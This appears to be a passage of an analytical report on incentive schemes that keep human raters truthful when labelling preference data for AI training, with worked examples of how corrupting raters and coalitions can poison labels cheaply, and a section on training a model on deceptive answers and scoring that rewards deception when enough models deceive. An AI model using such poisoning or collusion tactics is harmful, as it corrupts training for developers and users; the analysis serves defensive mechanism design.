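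A large enough payment can eliminate the all-lie equilibrium if some customers are always honest. Suppose the platform knows that 20% of customers report truthfully whatever the pay, though not which ones, and that all the others say "bad". Only 10% of reports then say "good", so at a scale of $25 a match on "good" pays 25 × (1/0.1 − 1) = $225. A self-interested customer who saw good service and says so has a 13.6% chance (0.2 × 0.68) of winning $225 and otherwise loses $25, for an expected gain of $9. Reporting "bad" has an expected loss of $1. The $10 difference exactly cancels the extra refund from lying, so any scale above $25 makes truth the better choice and the all-lie equilibrium disappears. Each customer who switches to the truth increases the next customer's incentive to switch.

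In this example, doubling the original scale to $27.78 is enough for any positive share of honest customers. But with one honest customer in a hundred, a match on "good" would pay more than $5,000 and happen less than 1% of the time. The result then depends heavily on the assumption that raters are indifferent to risk. A rating company probably employs a far larger share of honest raters than that, though, and the self-interested raters only need to believe that the honest ones exist.

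### What the price depends on

The price of $5 per rater holds only under favourable conditions. The table changes one condition at a time, keeping R at $1,000 and n at 100. Its last column adds α to every payment so no rater has to pay the company.

| Case | Gain from one lie | Scale needed | Expected pay per rater | Expected pay if no payment is negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | $10 | $13.89 | $5 | $18.89 |
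| Raters are right 60% of the time | $10 | $125 | $5 | $130 |
| All-or-nothing refund, 10% chance that one report decides it | $100 | $138.89 | $50 | $188.89 |
| 20 raters count one another's refunds | $200 | $277.78 | $100 | $377.78 |
| All 100 raters count one another's refunds | $1,000 | $1,388.89 | $500 | $1,888.89 |

Limited liability matters more here than in the web-service case, where the provider can subtract a lost side-payment from a customer's refund. A rating company has nothing to subtract it from when the rater's gain is political or comes from a third party. The extra cost is largest on questions where honest raters often disagree. If they are right only 60% of the time, δ falls to 0.08 and the company has to pay $130 per rater instead of $18.89. Honest raters presumably disagree this often on many political questions, where outside incentives are also likely.

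In the third row, each report no longer moves the outcome by the same small amount, 1/n. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a lie is worth R times the chance that it tips the result. This chance can be far below 1%, in which case a smaller payment than in the original example is enough to make raters truthful. It can also be close to one, if the liar knows that the count is right at the threshold. Goel and colleagues mention that thresholds lead to different results, but leave them to further work.

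The last two rows drop the assumption that raters ignore each other's gains and make no side deals. If 20 raters count one another's refunds, one lie is worth 20 × $10 to the group, so the scale has to be 20 times larger. The company must offer this larger scale to everyone because it doesn't know who the 20 are. A group that also matches its false reports loses less by lying. If all 100 raters count one another's refunds, the side-payments come to $50,000, and the platform saves nothing compared with letting everyone lie.

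The company also has to know R. If it is unsure, it can guess high, and a guess ten times too high raises the side-payments from $500 to $5,000. It can therefore afford a large overestimate when the incentive has a plausible upper limit. Guessing high helps less when the rater is motivated by conviction or backed by a foreign government's budget.

The same algebra applies to preference labels. Suppose a company buys n labels on some topic, each label has the same influence, and making all of them false would be worth V to a rater. One false label is then worth V/n, and the earlier deterrence condition reduces to

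$$n \times s \ge V$$

Under output agreement, the stake is 3.6 of the 6.8 cents an honest label earns, so the company can deter a lone rater whose gain is below about 53% of what it pays for labels on that topic. That limit is $360 for 10,000 labels and $36,000 for a million, and it rises only because the company pays for more labels. Such a stake can deter someone who would enjoy seeing a rival's product marked down, but it would do little to deter a firm that would earn millions from the change. The calculation also assumes that the model shifts gradually as false labels accumulate.

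### Votes that settle bets

Goel and colleagues built on work about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out depending on a future event. Some of these markets have no central referee, so a group of arbiters votes on what happened. An arbiter may own contracts that pay more if the vote goes one way. In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2017) derive conditions under which a market can use trading fees to pay such arbiters to vote truthfully.

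Each contract pays $1 times the share of arbiters who vote "yes", so with m arbiters one vote changes its value by at most $1/m. An arbiter who holds 1,000 contracts and votes alongside 19 others can gain up to $50 by lying.

The peer-prediction payment then has to exceed this gain. An arbiter who matches a peer on "no" receives k × c, one who matches on "yes" receives k × (1 − c), and a mismatch pays nothing. The constant k scales the payments, and c, a number between 0 and 1, is usually the prior probability of a "yes" vote, taken from the market's closing price. Freeman and colleagues show that this choice of c can leave very little at stake for one of the two votes. In their example, 10% of arbiters read only conservative news and always believe the Republican candidate leads the polls, regardless of the actual results. If the closing price for "the Democrat leads" is already 0.89, an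 arbiter who finds that the Democrat leads can raise the estimated probability of a peer voting "yes" only to 0.90, and so loses almost nothing by voting "no".

They therefore set c halfway between the chance that a peer votes "yes" when the arbiter saw "yes" and the chance that a peer votes "yes" when the arbiter saw "no". The stake is then k times half the gap between these chances, whichever way the arbiter should vote. For "Will the Cleveland Cavaliers win the 2016 NBA playoffs?" the gap is close to 1, so k has to be about $100 to outweigh a $50 gain. For a vaguer question, such as whether a candidate will tell a lie in a debate, the gap might be 0.2, and k would have to be $500. Unlike the side-payments of Goel and colleagues, these payments are never negative.

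The proof also needs a cap on what any arbiter spends in the market, because otherwise the gain from lying has no limit. Traders are anonymous in this model, so the market cannot enforce the cap directly. Freeman and colleagues suggest choosing the arbiters only after trading has closed, so that nobody can buy contracts in a market they know they will judge. A rating company can similarly assign items at random. This stops raters from seeking out their target topic, but a rater who cares about the whole topic still gains from lying about any items on it that they are assigned.

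In March 2025, the platform Polymarket settled a $7 million bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April as "yes", without any official agreement (CoinDesk, 2025). Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes there, and many users suspected a large holder of manipulating the result. ForkLog relayed the allegation that one holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. Nobody has proved manipulation, but the voting system lacked both of the model's protections, since the outcome was all-or-nothing and one participant could hold far more than an equal share of the votes.

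### Advisers with a stake in the decision

Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Goel and colleagues. They find that no finite budget removes manipulation completely when experts care about the decision their reports inform. In their main example, a city asks experts for the probability of a hurricane to decide how much to spend on flood barriers, and an expert with ties to a construction company wants the city to spend more. The result holds even though the city can later observe whether a hurricane came and pay the experts for accuracy, which a company with no answer key for its raters' work cannot do.

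Wüthrich and colleagues explain why in an earlier version of their paper. Under a proper scoring rule, a small exaggeration barely lowers the expected score, because the score is flat at its peak, while the outside gain starts rising immediately and steadily. Suppose that overstating the probability by x costs an expert $1,000 × x² in expected pay and brings in $100 × x from the construction company. The expert does best to overstate by five percentage points, losing $2.50 and gaining $5. If the city multiplies its payments by ten, the expert does best to overstate by half a percentage point.

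So a larger reward shrinks the lie proportionally but never removes it. More generally, Wüthrich and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of the decision is at least the size of the outside incentives divided by the budget, times a measure of how sensitive the decision is to the reports. They also design a payment rule that comes close to this limit for one family of decisions by concentrating the rewards where the decision is most sensitive. Consulting more experts also helps, although on a fixed budget each expert has less reason to make an effort.

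A finite reward suffices in the refund example because a customer can report only "good" or "bad", so any lie costs the full stake. Preference labels share this advantage only partly, because raters are surer of some comparisons than of others. A rater who is only 55% confident that answer A is better matches an accurate peer with probability 0.53 by saying A and 0.47 by saying B. Under output agreement, reversing this label costs 0.6 cents instead of 3.6, and reversing a true toss-up costs nothing. A corrupting rater can therefore give every close call to the favoured side at almost no cost. Each such label does less harm than a blatant lie, but together they could still tilt a model.

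Accuracy payments are more likely to work when the expert's interest in the outcome comes from a bribe. Suppose the construction company earns 10 cents on each dollar the city spends, and offers an expert one of those cents. If the city would have spent $10 million anyway, the bribe costs at least $100,000, and it pays off only if spending rises by more than $1.1 million. Larger accuracy payments reduce how far the expert will shift the report, and above a certain budget for these payments, no bribe is worthwhile. Wüthrich and colleagues prove this for a rational briber who shares a fixed fraction of the gain. Only the earlier result holds for an expert who privately wants higher barriers, because that expert doesn't have to be bribed.

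### Paying in influence

Some platforms reward accurate raters with more say over the result. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, design such a scheme for services like navigation apps, where a language model describes traffic and drivers judge its descriptions. Each worker reports a probability that one answer is better than another. The platform averages the reports, giving each worker a weight, and trains the model on the averages. It later learns the truth from road sensors and updates the weights by

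$$w_{t+1} = w_t \times (1 - a \times \text{mean squared error in round } t)$$

where the step size a controls how quickly errors reduce a worker's weight. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. Squared error is a proper score, so a worker who wants as much weight as possible reports honestly. Hao and Duan prove this, and also prove that the platform's average loss approaches that of the best single worker over time. In a simulation with five workers and 500 rounds, the most accurate one ended with over 90% of the total weight. They also show that a common alternative, which estimates reliability from agreement among the workers, lets workers gain weight by siding with the majority.

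Hao and Duan assume that workers want only weight (or pay that depends on it) and do not care what the platform does with their reports. This might be true of a self-interested rater. But a corrupting rater values weight because it makes later lies more effective, so the scheme gives that rater a reason to build up weight before lying.

In an example with five raters and 500 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives a step size of about 0.053. Four of the raters are right 80% of the time and report a confidence of 0.8, so their mean squared error is 0.16. The fifth wants to corrupt the model but starts out honest, and is right 90% of the time with a mean squared error of 0.09. After 250 rounds, the fifth rater has 2.6 times the weight of each of the others and 39% of the total.

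The rater now inverts every report. The error jumps to 0.73, but the rater's weight takes 31 rounds to fall to the level of the others. Hao and Duan give a week as an example of a round, so this would take about seven months. On a pair where all five raters recognise the better answer, the weighted average in favour of that answer drops from 0.84 to 0.53 when the attack starts, so the model learns almost nothing from the comparison. Before the attack, the platform got 250 rounds of unusually good judgements, and it may even benefit overall if the damage is reversible.

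A targeted attack does better. If the same rater inverts only 5% of the reports, the mean squared error is 0.122, still below the honest colleagues' 0.16, so the attacker's weight keeps growing relative to theirs. In this example, a rater could invert almost 11% of reports before their weight started to fall relative to that of less accurate honest raters. Lies about items the platform never verifies don't reduce the attacker's weight at all, and most preference labels are never verified.

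*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which nobody can get a model closer to their own preferences by misreporting them. These rules don't use payments or weights. One of them lets a randomly chosen participant decide. This removes the reward for exaggerating, but a participant who sincerely prefers a harmful model can say so, and the rule counts that preference like any other.

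### Scores that shape the reporter

A human rater's motives exist before the payment scheme does. A language model in training is different, because the developer can use the score to change the model that produces the answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, do this with peer prediction. Several models answer the same question. A further model, which can be much smaller, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer as a clue. The model that supplied the clue receives the score

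$$\log P(\text{target answer} \mid \text{clue}) - \log P(\text{target answer})$$

so an answer earns more the better it helps to predict the other answers.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well. The scores are much less reliable outside technical subjects. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, which suggests they may work poorly for the subjective comparisons that companies send to human raters.

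The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that each participant's payoff is only its score. This is more plausible for a model trained only on the score than for a person with a cause. But if the developer also rewards the model for something else, such as pleasing users, that reward is an outside incentive and the proof no longer applies. The basic theorem also assumes that all participants have the same prior beliefs. Qiu and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, which shows that honesty is approximately optimal when the pools of answering and predicting models are large and varied enough.

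Both theorems cover the case where one participant deviates while the others stay honest. When Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter model as the predictor, the scores penalised a single deceptive model but favoured deception once two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

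## The case for paying self-interested raters and limiting the damage the others can do

Under deterrence, the same payment must both get careful work out of raters who want money and exceed what corrupting raters stand to gain. In a third view, the company pays self-interested raters to read carefully and report truthfully, and uses statistics to limit the harm the others can do. The company then no longer needs to know V, the value of corruption to an attacker, but it does need a rough idea of how many attackers there are.

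### Players who ignore incentives

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) studies a planner who writes the rules for n players, up to k of whom may do anything. These "faulty" players may have misunderstood the rules or may want to wreck the planner's project, and nobody knows who they are. Eliaz looked for strategies from which no ordinary player gains by deviating alone, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. With k = 0 this is the usual equilibrium, and with k = n − 1 each strategy has to be best whatever everyone else does. He proved that a planner with at least three players can achieve a broad class of goals this way if k is below n/2 − 1, which allows 48 faulty players in 100. But the ordinary players must know one another's preferences, which raters usually don't. In 2005 computer scientists proposed a similar model, called Byzantine-altruistic-rational, for networks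 of computers with different owners. Some participants may do anything, some always follow the rules, and some follow them when doing so benefits them, much like corrupting, honest and self-interested raters.

An ordinary equilibrium does not generally offer such protection, as Gradwohl and Reingold (2014) point out in *Fault tolerance in large games*. They also show that some games with many players already have some protection, roughly because each player has little effect on anyone else's payoff.

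### Paying for information

Schoenebeck and colleagues apply this division to peer prediction. In their model, n raters all judge the same m items. A single adversary controls a share α of the raters, and the rest are self-interested. The model has no honest raters, who would presumably help.

The scheme pays each self-interested rater for the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. Schoenebeck and colleagues use the version

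$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y} \left| P(x,y) - P(x)P(y) \right|$$

where P(x,y) is the share of items on which the rater reports x and the peer reports y. In the running example, two truthful raters both say "left" on 34% of items, both say "right" on 34%, and split each way on 16%. If their reports were unrelated, each combination would occur 25% of the time. Each of the four is off by 0.09, so the information is worth 0.18, the same as the reward under the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme. A rater who always says "left" earns nothing.

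Truth is the best strategy because nothing a rater does to an impression after forming it can add information about what the peer saw. Distorting the report can only lose some. But reversing every label loses none, so a rater who inverts everything still earns 0.18, where Dasgupta and Ghosh would have charged 0.18. Inverting 5% of labels costs 10% of the pay, as it does under their scheme. The payment punishes noise, and a corrupting rater who lies consistently gets full pay. (A company could at least notice a rater who disagrees with nearly everyone, and reverse the labels back.)

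The simplest way to run the scheme is to pick a random peer for each rater and compute the formula from their reports. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that truth is then within

$$4\left(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\right)\alpha + \text{sampling error}$$

of the best a self-interested rater can do. The random peer is a corrupting rater with probability about α, and since the payment lies between 0 and 1, such peers can shift average pay by about α. A correction for averaging over a slightly different set of peers adds about α more. The total then doubles, because the corrupting raters might lower the pay for truth in one case and raise the pay for lying in another. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to √(log m / m), which is about 0.03 for 10,000 items, before a constant that the proof leaves open.

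With 100 raters and plenty of items, the error is 4.04α, where α is the fraction of raters who are corrupting. Truthful reports are worth only 0.18, so the guarantee is empty once α passes about 4.5%, which means it holds with four corrupting raters but not five. If raters were always right, truthful reports would be worth 0.5 and the limit would rise to about 12%. If raters were right 60% of the time, truthful reports would be worth 0.02, and one corrupting rater among the 100 would make the guarantee empty.

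The scheme is probably more robust than this bound suggests. The argument about lost information also applies to corrupting peers, since they write their reports without seeing what the self-interested rater saw. A truthful report therefore carries at least as much information about their reports as a distorted one would. With enough items, a self-interested rater who expects the other self-interested raters to be truthful gains almost nothing by lying, however many corrupting raters there are. But the corrupting raters can still change a truthful rater's pay, which falls from 0.18 to about 0.144 if 20% of the crowd answers at random.

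### Truthful pay with up to half the crowd against it

Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, find a much higher limit under a weaker requirement, which is only that truth remains the best choice for a contributor whose peers are truthful apart from a share α of adversaries. In federated learning, people train a model on their own devices and send in the trained model instead of their data. Liu and Wei score a contributed classifier by how well its answers match another contributor's on the same unlabelled inputs, and deduct chance agreement as Dasgupta and Ghosh do.

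Their condition uses a classifier's two error rates, one for each of two possible answers. Let J be one minus the sum of these rates, so that a coin flip has J = 0 and a perfect classifier has J = 1. Truth remains best if

$$(1-\alpha) \times J > \alpha \times J^*$$

where J is the value for the truthful crowd and J* is the value for the best classifier anyone could build. If the truthful crowd is as good as that, the limit on α is one half. Raters who are right 80% of the time have J = 0.6, so if a perfect classifier is possible, the limit falls to 37.5%. For raters who are right 60% of the time it is about 17%. An adversary who knows the right answer and reports the opposite can outweigh more than one honest rater who is often mistaken.

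Telling the truth can still be a rater's best choice when it pays very little. Suppose 30% of the raters in the running example know the right answers and invert them. The peers' average value of J is then 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.12, down from 0.6. The stake drops from 3.6 cents to 0.72, and the extra pay for reading the answers instead of always saying "left" drops from 1.8 cents to 0.36. The company would have to pay five times as much per point to get the same effort from its self-interested raters.

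Liu and Wei also tested two sets of images with a 30% share of adversaries. On handwritten digits, which their classifiers identified correctly more than 99% of the time, scores fell as contributors misreported more. On small colour photographs, where accuracy was 62% for one classifier and 77% for the other, scores fell less steadily. These results fit the theory, although the test used only one kind of attack.

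All these guarantees assume that a rater chooses one strategy and applies it to every item. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) lets two raters change strategy as they go. If they move towards whichever strategy has earned the most so far, the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme eventually leads both to tell the truth or both to report the opposite. This is more encouraging than the 2014 experiment, in which workers playing a simpler game drifted towards untruthful reports. But assuming only that each rater does as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight isn't enough, because two raters can do that while following a sequence of answers that they agreed on in advance and that ignores the items.

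### Keeping corrupting raters out of the pay calculation

Robust estimation is a set of statistical methods whose results stay accurate when an adversary chooses a limited share of the data. Schoenebeck and colleagues use it to stop corrupting raters from distorting everyone else's pay. For each rater, their second mechanism works like this:

1. It divides the m items among the other n − 1 raters, so that each item pairs the rater with only one peer.
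2. Each peer thus supplies a batch of K pairs of reports, where K is m/(n − 1) rounded down.
3. A robust algorithm estimates from all the batches how often each combination of reports occurs.
4. The rater receives the mutual information in that estimate.

The batches limit the damage because a peer who lies often produces a batch that looks unusual. Suppose 5% of the peers are corrupting raters who invert what they see. If each peer supplies one pair, the estimated match rate falls from 68% to 66.2%, and no single mismatch looks suspicious. If each supplies 100 pairs, an honest batch matches 68% of the time with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, so a batch that matches 32% of the time stands out. To stay within two standard deviations of the honest rate, the corrupting peers have to keep their match rate near 59%, which lowers the estimate only to about 67.5%. With 10,000 pairs each,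 they can lower it by only about 0.05 points.

Qiao and Valiant (2017) give the algorithm in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. Their example was phone keyboards that learn from millions of users, some of whom might try to sabotage the suggested words. The algorithm's error is proportional to α/√K, so it approaches zero as the batch size K grows. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below α/√(2K), even with infinitely many sources.

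Their proof covers only α up to 1/900, so a company would need about 900 raters before the theorem allowed for even one corrupting rater. The proof also requires a number of batches proportional to 1/α², which is 810,000 at the limit, multiplied by a factor that grows with K. Taken literally, and ignoring an unstated constant, this means millions of raters who each judge every item. The algorithm may work with far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Feng and colleagues, one of whom helped design the mechanism, describe it as robust against "a small fraction of adversarial agents".

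Schoenebeck and colleagues note that their mechanism can use any batch-learning algorithm and tolerates the same share of adversaries as that algorithm. Qiao and Valiant say that more careful proofs would raise their limit slightly. A better algorithm could conceivably raise it much further, but never to one half, because at that share the data would fit the adversary's version as well as the true one.

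Later work has mostly made the algorithms faster. The running time of Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm doubles with every additional combination of reports. This doesn't matter for preference labels, which have four combinations, but marks out of five have 25, which means checking more than 33 million subsets. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) avoids the exponential growth but has a slightly larger error, and *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) cites other recent work that has fast algorithms needing as little data as possible. Research on the problem continues, and *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) combines it with protecting the privacy of each person who supplies a batch.

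Better algorithms can't remove the errors caused by honest differences between raters. The mechanism assumes that all pairs of non-adversarial raters agree equally often. If one truthful rater in a pair is right 85% of the time instead of 80%, the frequencies of the four combinations of their answers shift by 0.015 each, or 0.06 in total. Qiao and Valiant prove that when honest sources may differ from the target by this much, no algorithm can guarantee a total error below 0.12, however large the batches. Raters with different tastes would probably differ by more.

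### An attack on a few chosen items

The robust mechanism protects the pay of self-interested raters and an estimate of how raters' reports correlate across all the items. Because it treats the items as interchangeable, a corrupting rater who cares about 5% of them can determine what the model learns about those items while barely changing the overall estimate.

Schoenebeck and colleagues have another mechanism that comes closer to protecting individual items. It assumes that each item has a true label and that raters' errors are independent given that label. One group of raters supplies an estimate of how common each label is and how often raters get it wrong. The mechanism uses this estimate and a second group's reports on a separate set of items to infer the most likely label for each item in that set. It pays a third group for the information their reports carry about the inferred labels.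 The groups then swap roles. With enough raters, the inferred labels are all correct with high probability, including those the adversary has targeted.

The guarantee holds for chosen items because every rater judges every item. If 5% of the raters are corrupting, they supply about 5% of the reports on each item, and the honest majority outvotes them. In the running example, the inference step works even if about 13% of the raters are corrupting. But the preceding estimation step uses the same batch algorithm as before, and the proof requires that fewer than 1 in 2,700 raters be corrupting.

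A rating company usually buys only a few labels per pair, and may send some topics to specialists. Suppose it has 100 raters, four of them corrupting, and buys three labels for each pair. If the work is shared at random among all 100, a pair rarely gets two corrupting raters. But if one topic goes to ten specialists who include all four corrupting raters, a third of that topic's pairs get at least two of them, enough to make the worse answer win the vote. Another half get exactly one, and the worse answer wins if either of the two honest raters makes a mistake. The worse answer wins on about 53% of the topic's pairs, compared with 10% if all the specialists were honest. Corrupting raters are still only 4% of the workforce, few enough for even the simple payment scheme's guarantee to hold.

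The company also keeps paying the attackers, and the payment formula does little to expose them, since a rater who inverts every label still gets full pay. Scoring each topic separately would reveal more, but each batch would have fewer items, and attackers would make up a larger share of the raters on any topic where they had concentrated.

### What a few trusted ratings add

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) uses no payments and allows most of the raters to be adversaries. The company wants to find the best items in a large collection, for example the top half. Some known minimum share of raters is reliable. The rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The company also rates a small number of items itself.

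The organisation collecting the ratings needs ratings of its own, because agreement alone can't identify the honest side. If 40 raters tell the truth and 60 invert every label, their reports look the same as those of 60 truthful raters and 40 who invert. Steinhardt and colleagues give a more general version, in which the adversary copies the reliable raters' behaviour but shuffles the items, so the dishonest raters agree with each other as well as the honest ones do.

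But the adversary can make only a limited number of such groups. If 40% of raters are reliable, at most two separate groups can be that large, so the company only has to find out which of them to believe. Finding the groups is hard, because two raters in a large collection may not have rated any of the same items. Steinhardt and colleagues treat the ratings as a table with a row for each rater and most entries missing, and fill it in with a method that favours tables in which many rows are alike. They then compare the rows with the company's ratings and average those that fit best. The method also limits how many items can be counted as good in each row, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving extreme scores.

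The amount of work per person does not grow with the number of raters, provided the items don't outnumber them. Suppose 40% of raters are reliable and the company wants to select the top half of the items, with an average quality within 0.1 of the best possible selection on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring unstated constants, the formulas give about 780 ratings for the company and more than 300,000 for each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues think the second number is unnecessarily high. The formula they hope for would reduce it to about 230, but they have not proved it.

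The company makes these ratings after everyone else has finished, so it doesn't have to hide them among the raters' work as it would ordinary test questions, and an adversary can't behave well only on the tests. The ratings don't have to be free of errors, and the reliable raters only have to rank items in roughly the same order as the company. When at least half the sources are bad, Qiao and Valiant suggest either using a small amount of verified data or letting the algorithm return several answers, though somebody then has to choose between those answers.

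Trusted ratings don't replace payment, because Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the reliable raters are already doing careful work. A company that hires self-interested raters still has to give them a reason to read what they rate. It could tell them in advance that it will check some of their labels against the same trusted ratings and pay them accordingly.

A targeted attack can still succeed, because the guarantee covers only average quality. If the company selects 1,000 items and allows an average loss of 0.05, up to 50 of them could be worthless. Halving the permitted loss multiplies the company's own work by about four and the raters' work by 16 under the proved formula.

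A company needs fewer trusted ratings if it concentrates them on the topics where an attack would matter. Suppose two camps of raters agree on everything except one topic, where one camp inverts its labels. A trusted rater who is right 80% of the time can identify the honest camp with about 99% confidence by rating 11 pairs on that topic. If the topic makes up 5% of the items and the company samples at random, the trusted rater has to rate about 220 pairs to get those 11.

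## How cheaply colluders and bribers beat the scoring

Peer-prediction schemes score raters against one another, so a rater loses less pay for a false label when other raters give the same one. Under output agreement in the running example, raters who all answer "left" without reading anything earn 10 cents a label, compared with 6.8 cents for honest work. A company would soon notice if every label was "left", though. It has more to fear from a small group that can profit by coordinating, or from one that is too small to profit but wants to corrupt the model anyway.

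### What a coalition earns

The multi-task scheme of Dasgupta and Ghosh makes "always left" worthless by deducting the agreement between reports on unrelated items. A coalition can get around the deduction with a rule that picks different sides on different items, such as preferring the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. This rule has nothing to do with quality, and it picks the left answer about half the time.

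Two members then always agree on a shared item and agree half the time on unrelated items, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A member whose peer is honest agrees half the time on both, and earns nothing. Two honest raters earn 0.18 from each other. If the coalition makes up a share c of a large crowd and the company picks peers at random, the average rewards are

$$\text{member: } 0.5c \qquad \text{honest rater: } 0.18(1-c)$$

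These are equal when 0.68c = 0.18, so members earn more than honest raters once they are 26.5% of the crowd. Output agreement has the same threshold, because the deduction is 0.5 for everyone. Dasgupta and Ghosh rely on keeping peers anonymous to prevent collusion, but that doesn't help here, because the rule gives all the members the same answer.

The company can take away most of the profit from this kind of collusion by checking pairs of raters for suspicious agreement. Two honest raters agree on 20 shared items in a row only about once in 2,200 tries, while two members always do. Members could hide by breaking the rule at random on one label in five, which lowers their agreement to 68%. But they would then earn only 0.18 from each other and would need more than half the crowd to come out ahead.

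A coalition that wants to corrupt the model has to care which answer it picks. Suppose that on certain chosen items its members always prefer the harmful answer, and that honest raters prefer it by mistake 20% of the time. Under output agreement, the chances of a match on those items are

$$\text{member: } c + 0.2(1-c) = 0.2 + 0.8c$$

$$\text{honest rater: } 0.68(1-c) + 0.2c = 0.68 - 0.48c$$

Setting these equal gives 1.28c = 0.48, so the break-even share is 37.5%. The multi-task scheme has the same break-even share if the company shuffles left and right.

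This coalition is also harder to spot. If its members rate honestly on the other 95% of items, any two of them agree 69.6% of the time overall, compared with 68% for two honest raters. They would have to rate about 3,400 of the same items before the difference reached two standard deviations.

Whether collusion pays depends on the coalition's share of the raters who see the chosen items. If a company sends a topic to ten specialists, four colluders among them exactly break even. With five, each colluder earns 5.6 cents a label on the chosen items, while each honest specialist earns 4.1 cents.

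A corrupting coalition also doesn't have to break even. In a large crowd, a lone rater who always prefers the harmful answer earns 4.8 cents less per label than an honest colleague. This is more than the usual stake of 3.6 cents because the rater never picks the better answer by accident. The loss falls to 3.5 cents if 10% of the crowd does the same, 2.2 cents at 20%, and about 1 cent at 30%. Each recruit reduces the others' losses, so a deterrent the company calculated for a lone liar will be too weak against a group.

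These thresholds compare members with the honest raters working alongside them, whose pay the coalition also drags down. People who only want money might instead ask whether they would earn more than if everybody were honest. That takes a larger coalition:

| What members do | Share needed to earn more than honest colleagues | Share needed to earn more than if everyone were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
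| Follow a shared rule unrelated to quality | 26.5% | 36% |
| Always prefer the harmful answer on chosen items | 37.5% | 60% |

Han and Tao (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, use the stricter comparison. They ask how large a group has to be before its members can change their reports together so that none of them loses and at least one gains, compared with universal honesty. For the original peer-prediction scheme with n raters, the largest harmless group is

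$$\left\lfloor (n-1)\frac{L}{G} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where L is the expected loss from misreporting to an honest peer, and G is the gap between the scores for a match and a mismatch. If the two possible reports are not equally common, L and G differ between them, and the company has to take the smaller result. With the quadratic score in the running example, L is 0.259 and G is 0.72. In a crowd of 100, groups of up to 36 can't profit, and a group of 37 can.

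In Han and Tao's example, one report is twice as common as the other, and 28 of 100 raters are enough to profit by colluding. (They give 27, but by their theorem that is the largest group that can't profit.) Switching to a logarithmic score raises the number to 29, so at least in this case the choice of formula hardly matters.

A member who has agreed to say "left" may back out after reading the answers and seeing "right". If raters join only when they expect to gain no matter what they see, the threshold in the running example rises from 37 to 54. Both results assume that raters can't talk to each other after seeing the item. They also assume that every member is motivated by pay, so neither result limits a group whose members will accept a loss.

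### Payments designed against collusion

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, worked out which kinds of collusion a company can defeat through its choice of payments. They consider reports with two possible values, such as whether a plumber did a good job, and assume the company knows the prior and that anyone outside the coalition reports honestly.

| Who colludes | What the colluders can do | What payments can achieve |
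| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | Agree beforehand on one strategy for all | Truth can be the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same fixed strategy |
| Everyone | Agree beforehand on different roles | Other equilibria remain, but they can leave some colluders worse off than under honesty |
| Everyone | Compare notes after seeing the item | No payments make truth strictly better |
| Everyone | Share the money | Nothing works |
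| Up to half the raters | Take different roles without sharing money | Truth can usually be each colluder's best choice whatever the others report |
| One person with several accounts | Control all those reports together | Truth can pay best even if only one report comes from somebody else |

The result in the third row occurs because a rater who already knows what all the others will report faces the same choice of payments whether they saw "left" or "right". The payments therefore can't favour reporting "left" in one case and "right" in the other.

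Where Jurca and Faltings succeed, they do so mainly by not rewarding unanimity. In the running example, suppose the company collects four reports on each pair and pays 20.8 cents to a rater whose report matches exactly two of the other three. This happens to a truthful rater with probability 0.326 and to one who inverts the report with probability 0.154. A truthful rater then earns 6.8 cents on average and the stake is 3.6 cents, both the same as under output agreement. But if all four raters say "left", none of them earns anything.

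The four could still arrange for three of them to say "left" and one to say "right". The three would earn 20.8 cents each and the fourth would get nothing. Jurca and Faltings assume that colluders can't pay one another, so they count on the fourth to refuse. But raters who label many pairs together can take turns being the odd one out, without paying one another. Each would average 15.6 cents a label, more than twice the honest wage. This only works if they know who else is rating the same pair, so a company can prevent it by assigning each pair to raters drawn at random from a large pool. Random assignment doesn't prevent collusion through the alphabet rule, because any number of strangers can follow it.

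Resisting collusion can also be expensive. Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems with 5 to 25 raters and computed the cheapest payments that would keep each colluder honest. The extra cost was close to zero while colluders made up less than a third of the raters, and rose steeply after that. No such payments exist when colluders make up more than half of the raters, because they can always choose reports that cancel out the honest ones.

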